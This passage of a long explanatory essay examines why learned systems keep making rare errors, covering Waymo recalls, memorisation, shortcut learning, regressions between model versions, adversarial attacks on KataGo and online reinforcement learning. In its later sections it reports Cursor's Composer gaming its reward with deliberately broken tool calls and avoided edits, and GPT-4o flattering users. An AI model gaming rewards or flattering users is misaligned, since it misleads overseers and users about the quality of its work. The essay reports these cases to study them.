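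Waymo then took its cars off all freeways. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. A second freeway recall followed, covering 4,488 vehicles. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways while Waymo works on a fix.

All 13 spring entries happened on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, and several can do so before an engineer has seen the first recording. This clustering makes progress harder to measure, because 13 failures on three days give a less precise estimate of the underlying rate than 13 independent ones would. Much of the harm can also come before any retraining. A faster response is to direct the whole fleet away from a closure as soon as one car has entered it, which needs good communication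 but no learning by the driving model.

### Flooded roads and police signals

The flood recall concerns a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down but kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that it responded the same day by using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

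Neither document mentions a later flood incident, so this is not a known case of a failure that came back. It does show that detecting a hazard is not enough. The car had already detected the water and needed software that would respond by stopping, so more pictures of floodwater would not necessarily have helped.

On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another because its cars did not always stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* says the problem occurs at intersections where officers direct traffic. Waymo had already updated the software when it filed, but the recall is only about two weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether the fix will last.

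### Three kinds of cause

In each of these failures, a car kept moving when it should have stopped or stayed out, but the causes fall into three groups. The software may fail to recognise the situation, it may recognise it but prioritise another goal, or a person may give it wrong advice.

| Failure | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Another goal took priority: not blocking the bus | New software |
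| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Wrong human advice, after the software failed to settle whether the signals were active | Tests of stop-arm lighting |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Closure signs not recognised | Freeway restrictions, then better handling of closures |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Zone not recognised, or avoiding other hazards took priority | Freeway restrictions, then new software and more remote help |
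| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Not yet clear | No freeway driving |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Water detected, but the car only slowed | No driving where the flood risk is high |
| Police hand signals, 2026 | Not yet clear | New software |

The flood case fits the second group only loosely, because Waymo does not say whether another goal outweighed stopping. The software may have treated slowing down as a sufficient response to water.

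The right fix depends on the cause. If a car does not recognise a closed ramp, training it on examples of closed ramps should help. If it recognises a school bus but moves to let the bus through, engineers have to change how it weighs staying stopped against making way. If a remote worker misjudges the signals, the company may need to give its staff better training or a clearer view of the scene. Retraining the driving model on that event could do harm if the worker's mistaken "No" went into the data as a correct label.

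The January violation in Austin had the same outcome as the autumn ones but came from a different fault. A company that closes a case after fixing one cause can make many successful repairs while the same outcome keeps happening.

### Keeping cars away from the problem

Several of the remedies worked by restricting the conditions in which the system could drive. This can be the right decision because it protects people immediately, while a software fix may take months. It also lowers the number of failures without any learning.

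Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 freeway construction zones a year and wrongly enters ten of them. The company then restricts freeway driving, so its cars encounter only 100 a year. If the cars are no better at handling the zones, they will wrongly enter about one. The number of failures has fallen by 90%, but the failure rate is still 1% per zone. When the company lifts the restriction, failures will return to about ten a year.

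How well a restriction works also depends on knowing where the hazard is. Waymo can keep its cars off every freeway, which should prevent almost all failures in freeway construction zones. Floods are harder to avoid because a weather forecast or a map can miss a flooded underpass. A car that reached one could still slow down and drive in.

The school bus case shows that a restriction can have drawbacks. Austin ISD wanted Waymo's cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, a total of more than eight hours a day. Cummings, who thought Waymo should have agreed, described the sacrifice as only about an hour and a half. Koopman accused the company of gambling with children's lives. But human drivers, who also pass stopped buses, would have taken over some of the trips. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, the vast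 majority by people.

Avoiding a situation also means collecting no driverless experience of it. To compensate, Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The specialist can stop the car from entering a construction zone, which also gives Waymo human corrections that its driverless cars lack. But these tests cover far fewer miles than a full service, so they will encounter fewer of the rare layouts that cause trouble.

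### Failure to learn or growing exposure

The continuing incidents have two possible explanations. Waymo's data engine may have failed to teach the cars something any competent driver knows, even after the company had recorded the failure, diagnosed it and released a fix. Or the cars may have become better at handling each bus or construction zone, but met so many more of them that incidents continued. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many buses and construction zones the cars met before and after each fix.

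In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. In its public summary of the recall query, NHTSA withholds even the total number of incidents.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). This is the only public hint of how often the cars encounter school buses. If the figure was 3,000 a week, the 1.5 weekly violations in Austin alone would make the failure rate at least 1 in 2,000. But Peña did not say how many of the buses had stopped with their lights flashing. If only one in ten had, the failure rate for those encounters would be at least 1 in 200.

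#### What "a majority" allows

Waymo's mileage offers a rough way to interpret NHTSA's statement. Its published totals imply that the cars drove nearly 30 million miles between mid-September 2025, when the faulty release was in wide use, and 17 November. They drove about 120 million more by the end of June 2026. If the rate of incidents per mile had stayed the same, about 80% of the incidents over the whole period would have come after the fix.

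| Share of incidents after the fix | Implied change in the rate per mile |
|---|---|
| 51% | Fell by about three-quarters |
| 80% | Hardly changed |
| 90% | More than doubled |

"A majority" is compatible with all three rows. The calculation also assumes that the cars met stopped buses at the same rate per mile in both periods and that people were equally likely to notice a violation. People were probably more likely to notice one in the later period, after a federal investigation and months of news coverage.

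Austin's count alone can't explain NHTSA's majority of incidents after the fix. At least 14 of the 24 violations the district had recorded by mid-January happened before the fix was fully in place, so at most ten came after it. If NHTSA counted all 24, it must know of at least five more incidents after the fix, whether from other places, from later in 2026 or from Waymo's own monitoring, which may have caught incidents no school district saw.

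#### What the absence of citations adds

Waymo's claim of no citations since March suggests a large improvement. Between 25 September and 14 November 2025, its cars received 12 citations linked to the original fault, or about 1.7 a week. If there were none in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026, the earlier rule for clean records gives a highest plausible rate of 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 a week, less than a tenth of the autumn 2025 rate. The fleet was also larger by then, so the rate per bus probably fell even further.

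This holds only if Waymo's count is complete and school districts and police were still issuing citations as readily as before. The 12 citations also came from the period when the fault was at its worst, so part of the fall comes from removing a regression. Still, every bus in Austin has cameras, so violations are unlikely to have continued there at the old rate for 20 school weeks without a citation. Most likely, the November update removed one cause, other causes kept producing violations through the winter, and later changes made violations much rarer. If NHTSA's query reveals many uncited violations after March, this explanation could be wrong.

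#### Why growing exposure explains less on freeways

The more hopeful reading is weaker for construction zones. Waymo's recall lists 13 entries in roughly the first six months of public freeway service, about two a month. After service resumed on 25 June, Waymo had 11 known incidents in four and a half months, slightly more than two a month. The failure rate per zone could have halved only if the cars met more than twice as many construction zones a month as before.

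That is possible, but the number of vehicles covered by the two recalls rose by only 16%, from 3,871 to 4,488. Each car may have driven more on freeways, and the amount of roadworks varies with the season. On the other hand, Waymo restricted freeway driving in April after the Phoenix entries, so exposure in the first period was lower than in six months of full service. This makes the later figure look slightly better by comparison.

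The counts are also too small and too clustered for a firm conclusion. Three cars at one closure on 5 November account for more than a quarter of the later incidents. It is unclear whether there were no incidents between 25 June and 1 October, or whether Waymo's review for the second recall only started in October. If there were none, a release or a new type of closure in the autumn might have caused the later incidents, as with the school buses. If some did occur in that period, the June fix may have been even less effective than it appears from these counts.

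Waymo could settle much of this by using its own logs to calculate, for each software release, the share of all the construction zones its cars encountered that they entered. It could then test the June software and its successor on recordings of the autumn closures that engineers had kept out of training. The DMV has not said publicly what evidence it will accept before lifting the ban, but a failure rate per construction zone would be far more informative than another few months without a reported incident.

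## Why simple errors survive more data and larger models

In its recall reports, Waymo traces its cars' failures to particular software faults. Simple errors also persist in image classifiers, language models and Go programs, and research on these systems suggests several general causes. Training may give a rare error too little weight, or the data may contain too few examples of it. A system may rely on a cue that works only in common situations. An update may break something that used to work, and some situations never arise in a system's ordinary experience.

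### A rare error barely changes the training objective

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of error averaged over all the training examples. For many networks, the loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Take an invented network that gives the right answer a probability of 90% in ordinary cases, for a loss of 0.105. In one case per million it gives the right answer only 1%, for a loss of 4.605. Raising that 1% to 90% would lower the average loss by

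(4.605 − 0.105) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0000045

This is about 0.004% of the total. Raising the network's probability in ordinary cases from 90% to 90.0004% would reduce the average loss by as much. If a change to the weights fixed the rare error but added more loss in ordinary cases than it removed, the average loss would go up and training would steer the weights away from that change. More data from the same source doesn't change this balance, because the rare case still makes up one example in a million.

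Engineers can shift the balance by giving rare examples more weight. If each one counts 10,000 times, fixing the rare error improves the objective by 0.045, enough to outweigh a drop from 90% to about 86% in the probability of the correct answer in ordinary cases. A network that chose its answers according to these probabilities would make about 40,000 more errors per million cases to avoid one rare error. That could be a sensible trade if the rare error kills someone and the common ones are brief hesitations, but somebody has to decide how much worse the rare error is.

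The same modest reweighting of training examples can lower the error rate on one dataset and raise it on another. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers and counted an image twice if an earlier network had classified it correctly. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the error rate fell from 30.3% to 29.3%. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, it rose from 41.1% to 45.5%. The extra weight did not go to rare images, so the experiment doesn't measure how much fixing a rare error increases other errors.

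Rare and common cases compete in this way when a network has too few parameters to handle both, or when its inputs don't distinguish them. A larger network can solve the first problem. But if a rope across the road is too thin to show up in the camera image, the car needs a better sensor, because neither a larger network nor a heavier weight on rare cases will help.

### Rare examples have to be memorised

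A large network can fit even an example that appears only once in its training data. Textbooks often treat this as a fault, because a network that memorises its examples may have learned nothing general. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that when data has a long tail, a learner cannot get close to the lowest achievable error without memorising. Feldman's definition compares training runs with and without the example:

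memorisation = P(right answer | trained with the example) − P(right answer | trained without it)

If a network gives the right response to a rope clip in 95% of training runs that include the clip and 10% of those that leave it out, the score is 0.85.

The argument assumes that data consists of many subpopulations, like the kinds of situation in the tail model, and that many of them appear only once in the training data. The learner can't tell whether such an example is an outlier that will never recur or the first of a subpopulation that will appear again. Ignoring these examples would do little harm if the data had no long tail, because nearly all of them would be outliers. With a long tail, however, subpopulations seen once in training make up a noticeable share of future cases.

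An extension of the Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of the kinds seen exactly once as about twice the number of kinds seen exactly twice, divided by n. In the earlier log of 200 unusual road situations, nine kinds appeared twice, so the estimate for the twelve kinds that appeared once is 2 × 9 ÷ 200, or 9%. A system that learned only from repeated kinds, and could not generalise to the others, would fail in those 9% of future unusual situations as well as in the 6% that are of new kinds.

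Experiments support part of this account. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), the more atypical an example is, the less consistently networks predict it from other data, as one would expect from the theory. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. The theory also doesn't specify how similar a new case must be to the memorised one. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can combine memorised rare examples to handle new combinations, such as a rope in heavy rain.

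If Feldman is right, developers should be careful about removing odd examples from their data or limiting the influence of any single example, as some privacy methods do. But mislabelled examples also look odd. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that useless or mislabelled examples have the same strong effect on a network's answer to the example itself as useful rare ones do. Only the useful ones help with other cases, and it is hard to know in advance which those are. A second person could check the labels of the one-off examples, which would take much less work than checking the whole dataset.

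### Shortcuts that work in common cases

A shortcut is a cue that usually accompanies the right answer without being the reason for it. Most closed streets have cones or barriers, so a network may learn that cones mean "closed". If 999 of 1,000 recorded closures have cones, the rule identifies 99.9% of them. Ten times as much driving records about 10,000 closures, about 10 of them without cones, and the rule still identifies 99.9%. The fleet also passes millions of open streets without cones, which all seem to confirm that no cones means "open". With more of this data, the network may therefore become more confident that a street closed only by a rope is open.

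The network could learn a better rule from the few closures without cones, but the shortcut already works for nearly all the other examples, so only a small part of the loss drives the network to learn that rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for one simple artificial task that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, favours a shortcut.

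Real systems use many shortcuts of this kind. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, infrequent words and rules of thumb in medical data. It also notes that average accuracy can be high while accuracy for some groups is unacceptably low. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in the training text cause language models to make consistent, highly confident errors that persist in larger models.

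The design of a network can affect which cues it uses. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on the same million games of Go between strong human players. They tested both networks on ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag across the board. People find ladders fairly simple, but the outcome can depend on a stone far from where the chase begins. A network built only from layers that process small neighbourhoods recognised ladders with 59% accuracy. A network that also had transformer layers, which relate every point on the board to every other, reached 80%, with about half the error rate of the first.

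Another remedy is to train on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that 15 models that answer questions about images, including the best available at the time, frequently relied on shortcuts. Training on synthetic counterexamples improved answers even on kinds of shortcut that were not in the training set, which is encouraging because developers can't list every shortcut in advance. But overall performance got worse. A shortcut usually gives the right answer, so a model that stops using it needs a replacement that works at least as well.

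### Updates that break what used to work

Yan and colleagues use the term "negative flip" for a case that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. To show how easily this happens, they trained the same image network twice on the same data, with different random starting weights. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the flips were evenly split, replacing one version with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of the images and fix errors on another 5%, leaving average accuracy unchanged. Training finds weights with a low average error, and many different sets of weights have the same average error but fail on different images.

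Language models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows results for GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge). "Lost" is the share of questions the old version answered correctly that the new version got wrong.

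| Update | GSM8K: change in accuracy | GSM8K: lost | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy | MMLU-Pro: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +3.1 points | 2.6% | +2.1 points | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +4.8 | 8.1% | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +12.7 | 23.6% | +1.8 | 28.3% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +9.2 | 4.2% | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +35.6 | 4.9% | +14.2 | 24.7% |

The MMLU-Pro losses are probably less serious than they look. Llama 3 answered only 32% of those questions correctly, and each has up to ten options. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, about a quarter of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and a new version could lose most of those without losing any knowledge. Lucky guesses are much less likely on GSM8K, where the answer is a number, so the Mistral update is the more worrying result. The new version failed on nearly a quarter of the problems the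 old one had solved, even though its overall score rose by almost 13 points.

Sheng and Lu asked each question once, so some flips could be due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 to 3.1, 11.0% of the questions became reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, 15.3% became reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse, although shuffling the version labels showed that the Qwen losses could be due to chance. For the Llama pair, a quarter of the changes that single tests flagged were not reliable, and single tests missed 42% of the reliable changes.

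Larger models regress too. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could pass on web links and access tokens unaltered and before they expired. Across successive versions in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the success rate rose from 23% to 71%, fell to 49% and then rose to 75%. The researchers attribute the fall to additional training for agent tasks. The test had only 33 tasks, each run three times, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

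#### What the countermeasures cost

Yan and colleagues' main remedy trains the new network to match the old one's outputs, especially on images that the old one classified correctly. When both networks were of the same type, the method cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of all images, while the error rate rose only slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. The method is sensitive to its settings. Increasing the extra weight on previously correct images from 10 to 20 raised the error rate from 30.4% to 33.6% and brought negative flips back up to 6.9%.

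Reducing negative flips raised the error rate much more when the new network was larger and had more training data, as in many real updates. Negative flips fell from 3.6% to 2.3%, but the error rate was 28.6% instead of 23.8%. Avoiding roughly a third of the flips removed about 40% of the update's benefit. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks worked better. In the simplest test, negative flips were 1.7% and the error rate was lower, but this took 16 times as many parameters.

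Another option is to keep the old model running and use it for questions where the new one seems likely to regress. Sheng and Lu sent 10% of questions back to the old model in three trials. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, didn't change in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third, because the old model also gave wrong answers that the new one would have got right. The operator must also pay to run two models.

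Developers can also save examples of solved tasks and check each update against them, but this protects only the kinds of task they save. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an update to an agent's harness, the instructions and software around the language model. In three categories with saved examples, the agent solved 38 test tasks both before and after the update. In two categories without saved examples, it solved nine before the update and none after.

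None of these experiments covers failures as rare as one in a million. A test set of 10,000 examples would contain, on average, 0.01 such cases, so an update could break the system's handling of them without the results showing it.

### Situations that ordinary experience never visits

In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its public training run, which began in 2020, has produced 95.3 million training games. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo, could query that copy's network, and was trained with 14% as much computing power as KataGo.

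The attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play better than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs can easily beat the attacker. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

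Self-play does little to correct this misjudgement. Both players use the same network, so when one overlooks a threat to its ring, the other overlooks it too. In the tail model, the situation has a probability close to zero in self-play and close to one against this attacker. Another ten million ordinary games would therefore provide very little evidence about how KataGo would do against it.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that examined 32 positions per move. But with further training, the attacker learned a variation that won 47% of games against the same network, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

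Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and also tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program built on a transformer to check whether the flaw came from KataGo's type of network.

| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
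|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Retrained encirclement | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 network | New trick without encirclement | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Retrained encirclement | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
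| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Retrained encirclement | 65,536 | 78% |

The new attack makes KataGo give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks all use rings that differ in size, position or the stones inside them. These differences are minor to a person, but what the defended networks learned about one ring did not reliably carry over to others.

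The defences stopped attacks already used against the networks, and made new ones require more computing power or succeed less often when KataGo examined many positions. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Producing that collection is difficult because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them in the nine-round experiment.

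Network design may also help. Ju and colleagues' mixed network reduced the encirclement attack's success from 70% to 24%. However, they tested it on 24 recorded games rather than against an attacker trained to beat the new network, and KataGo's defended networks had also done well against old attacks. These attacks predate the larger and stronger networks that KataGo released in March and April 2026, so the results do not show whether those networks still have the weakness.

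Go is a harsher test than driving in one respect, because other road users rarely study a car to defeat it. But a driverless fleet's experience also leaves out some conditions, such as those in a new city.

### Errors that did disappear

Some errors can be eliminated. Before discovering the encirclement attack, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After a hand-written rule restricted when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. The rule worked well because it is easy to specify exactly when passing is safe, whereas nobody has written an equally simple rule for every possible ring of stones. Targeted data can work too, as when Tesla used fleet recordings to stop its cars from braking for parked vehicles.

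Increasing model size can also fix errors. In Wang, He and colleagues' test with links and tokens, the Qwen 3.5 models with up to 4 billion parameters never succeeded. The 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 57% of the time, and the largest, with 397 billion parameters, succeeded 71% of the time. According to the researchers, the smaller models could already call the tools, but the larger ones were better at holding back partway through a task.

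Newer models avoid some of the failures of older ones. *LifeVal* (2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, on 169 personal tasks. Only GPT-5.2 ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. Wrong information or recommendations were the most stable type of failure across the five models, which also often missed important details in personal conversations. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) replayed situations in which coding agents had once failed, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 handled several of them without the rules that users had added to prevent the failures. However, each test had only three runs, and a model that still fails half the time has a one in eight chance of passing all three.

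An error can also become intermittent. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), the share of tasks that Claude Opus solved at least once in three attempts rose from 80.8% with version 4.6 to 91.3% with version 4.8, but the share it solved in all three rose only from 70.8% to 75.2%. Much of the progress therefore came on tasks that the newer model could solve, but not reliably.

### Telling slow progress from none

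The most direct way to tell whether an error is shrinking is to measure that error's rate at several amounts of data or model sizes. If the rate falls from 4% to 2% with ten times the data and to 1% with a hundred times, the error is shrinking, but at that pace it would take almost nine tenfold increases to reach one in 10,000. For a company that can collect only a hundred times as much data, the error is persistent in practice, even though its rate never stops falling.

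Detecting that a new version has halved the rate of a rare error takes about 47 failures from the old version, as in the earlier calculation for crashes. If the error occurs once in 1,000 ordinary cases, each version must be tested on about 47,000 cases. Testing only the difficult situation takes far fewer. If the old version fails in 2% of street closures, for example, about 2,350 closures per version are enough.

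A flat curve can still be misleading. The small Qwen 3.5 models all had a success rate of zero, so somebody who tested only those would have missed the jump to 57% at a slightly larger size. Changing one factor at a time gives better evidence about the cause. If more ordinary data makes no difference but a hundred counterexamples reduce the error, the data was probably missing the right cases. If a larger network does better on the same data, the old one was probably too small. If neither helps, the next things to check are the inputs and the design of the network.

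A falling curve can also mislead if the test never changes. KataGo's defence seemed to have succeeded against the original attacker, and its weakness became clear only when the attacker was retrained. Developers need fresh variants of a known failure, preferably from people or programs looking for variants that still make the system fail. They can then track how much effort it takes to find the next failure. A driverless-car company could have a separate team design street closures in simulation and record how many it has to try before a car drives into one. If that number rises from ten to 10,000 over several releases, the cars are getting better at handling closures in general, not just the ones in the company's logs.

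## Learning during use: weight updates and external memory

Online learning keeps updating a model's weights during use, while external memory gives the model written notes. Both can correct a failure before the next ordinary release. Online learning has improved commercial products in small steps, but it needs many examples of a problem. External memory can work from one example, provided the system recognises which later cases it applies to.

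### New weights every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains a model called Tab on its users' reactions. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward and less likely if they earn a low one. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

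0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns most by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

This training method needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, because reactions to an older version no longer reflect what the model does. Cursor therefore releases each new version, collects reactions and trains again, repeating this cycle every 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so each cycle produces plenty of data.

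The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250. The new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253, so rejections would drop from 750 to about 537. On these figures, the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. Acceptance is also a weak test of correctness. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with a subtle bug and finds the bug a month later, training has already reinforced that suggestion.

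Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. In a trial comparing versions on real users, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives neither margins of error nor a separate figure for rare failures.

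Composer's training also rewarded some unwanted behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model called a software tool incorrectly, so the model started to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. The model also increasingly asked questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

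Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in simulation, because users who need working code are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. That is plausible for tricks common enough to change an average, but a trick that harmed one user in a million would hardly affect the number of edits.

### Practising one mistake away

The clearest evidence that a system can unlearn a specific mistake comes from robots. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot attempted a task, and people recorded whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an expert took over by remote control to correct a mistake, much as in DAgger.

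A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is complete. Training uses this estimate to label each of the robot's actions "positive" if it brought the task closer to completion than expected, and "negative" if it did not. All human corrections get the label "positive". The robot's model then learns from all the labeled actions, including those from failed attempts, and in use it receives the label "positive" as part of its instructions.

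On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour and failed about half as often. Amin and colleagues also tested whether they could remove a single error, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They started each attempt with the shirt in a position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

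Experience nearly eliminated this simple-looking failure, but the experiment made the difficult position common. If it came up once in 10,000 shirts, the robots would have to fold 12 million shirts to meet it 1,200 times. Engineers can set up the position deliberately, but only once they know it causes trouble. The robots also still failed in 3% of attempts, or about one in 33. The method needed people to label the results and reset the scene, and the model learned in batches between rounds rather than while it worked.

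### When users reward the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behavior to changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

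An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66, if ratings count for 20% of the total, but the flattering answer does, 0.75 to 0.65, if they count for 50%. Collecting ten times as many ratings would measure users' liking for flattery more precisely, but at the 50% weight the flattering answer would still get the higher reward.

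OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. It completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the old version on Monday. Real use therefore revealed within days a problem that the tests had missed, although user feedback had probably helped to cause it.

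### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that agents should learn mostly from long streams of their own interaction with the world, because the strongest models can learn less and less from human text and examples. It proposes basing rewards on the consequences of an action rather than on someone's advance judgement of it. People who have eaten a cake, for example, can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it. The essay's main evidence is AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

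By this standard, a thumbs-up is a poor reward because the user often gives it before acting on the advice. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A reward based on whether an edit is still in the code weeks later would be closer to what Silver and Sutton want. The GPT-4o case is therefore an argument against one kind of feedback and may not refute their proposal.

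A more serious objection is that a capable agent may find ways to earn the reward without doing what people want. Composer's broken tool calls are a mild example of this. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in a reply to the essay that its proposals do not prevent this kind of failure, because an agent could learn to manipulate the people who give it feedback. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could adjust the reward when they are unhappy with the results, but that works only if people notice the problem. They also concede that agents acting alone for long periods would give humans fewer chances to step in.

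Rare failures can persist even with a perfect reward. The rules of Go determine the winner unambiguously, yet self-play did not correct KataGo's weakness against encirclement. Silver and Sutton make a good case that experience can take systems beyond human examples, but we can infer little from AlphaProof's success about failures that its experience did not cover.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Frequent weight updates also risk catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages old abilities. A model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can show why. In an old case, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 2. In a new case, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the output should be 0. Both weights start at 1, which gives the correct output for the old case but not the new one.

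| Training | Weights | Old case (should be 2) | New case (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| New case only | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New case plus replay of the old one | 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 |
| New case with a limit on change | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Frozen weights plus an add-on of −1 for the new case | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |

Training on the new case alone doesn't find a pair of weights that handles both cases, although one exists. Replay finds such a pair by mixing old examples into the new training data. Penalizing changes to the weights protects the old case only partly and leaves the new one half wrong. A small add-on module works perfectly here because it affects only the new case. If it also affected the old case, it would produce the same error as ordinary training.

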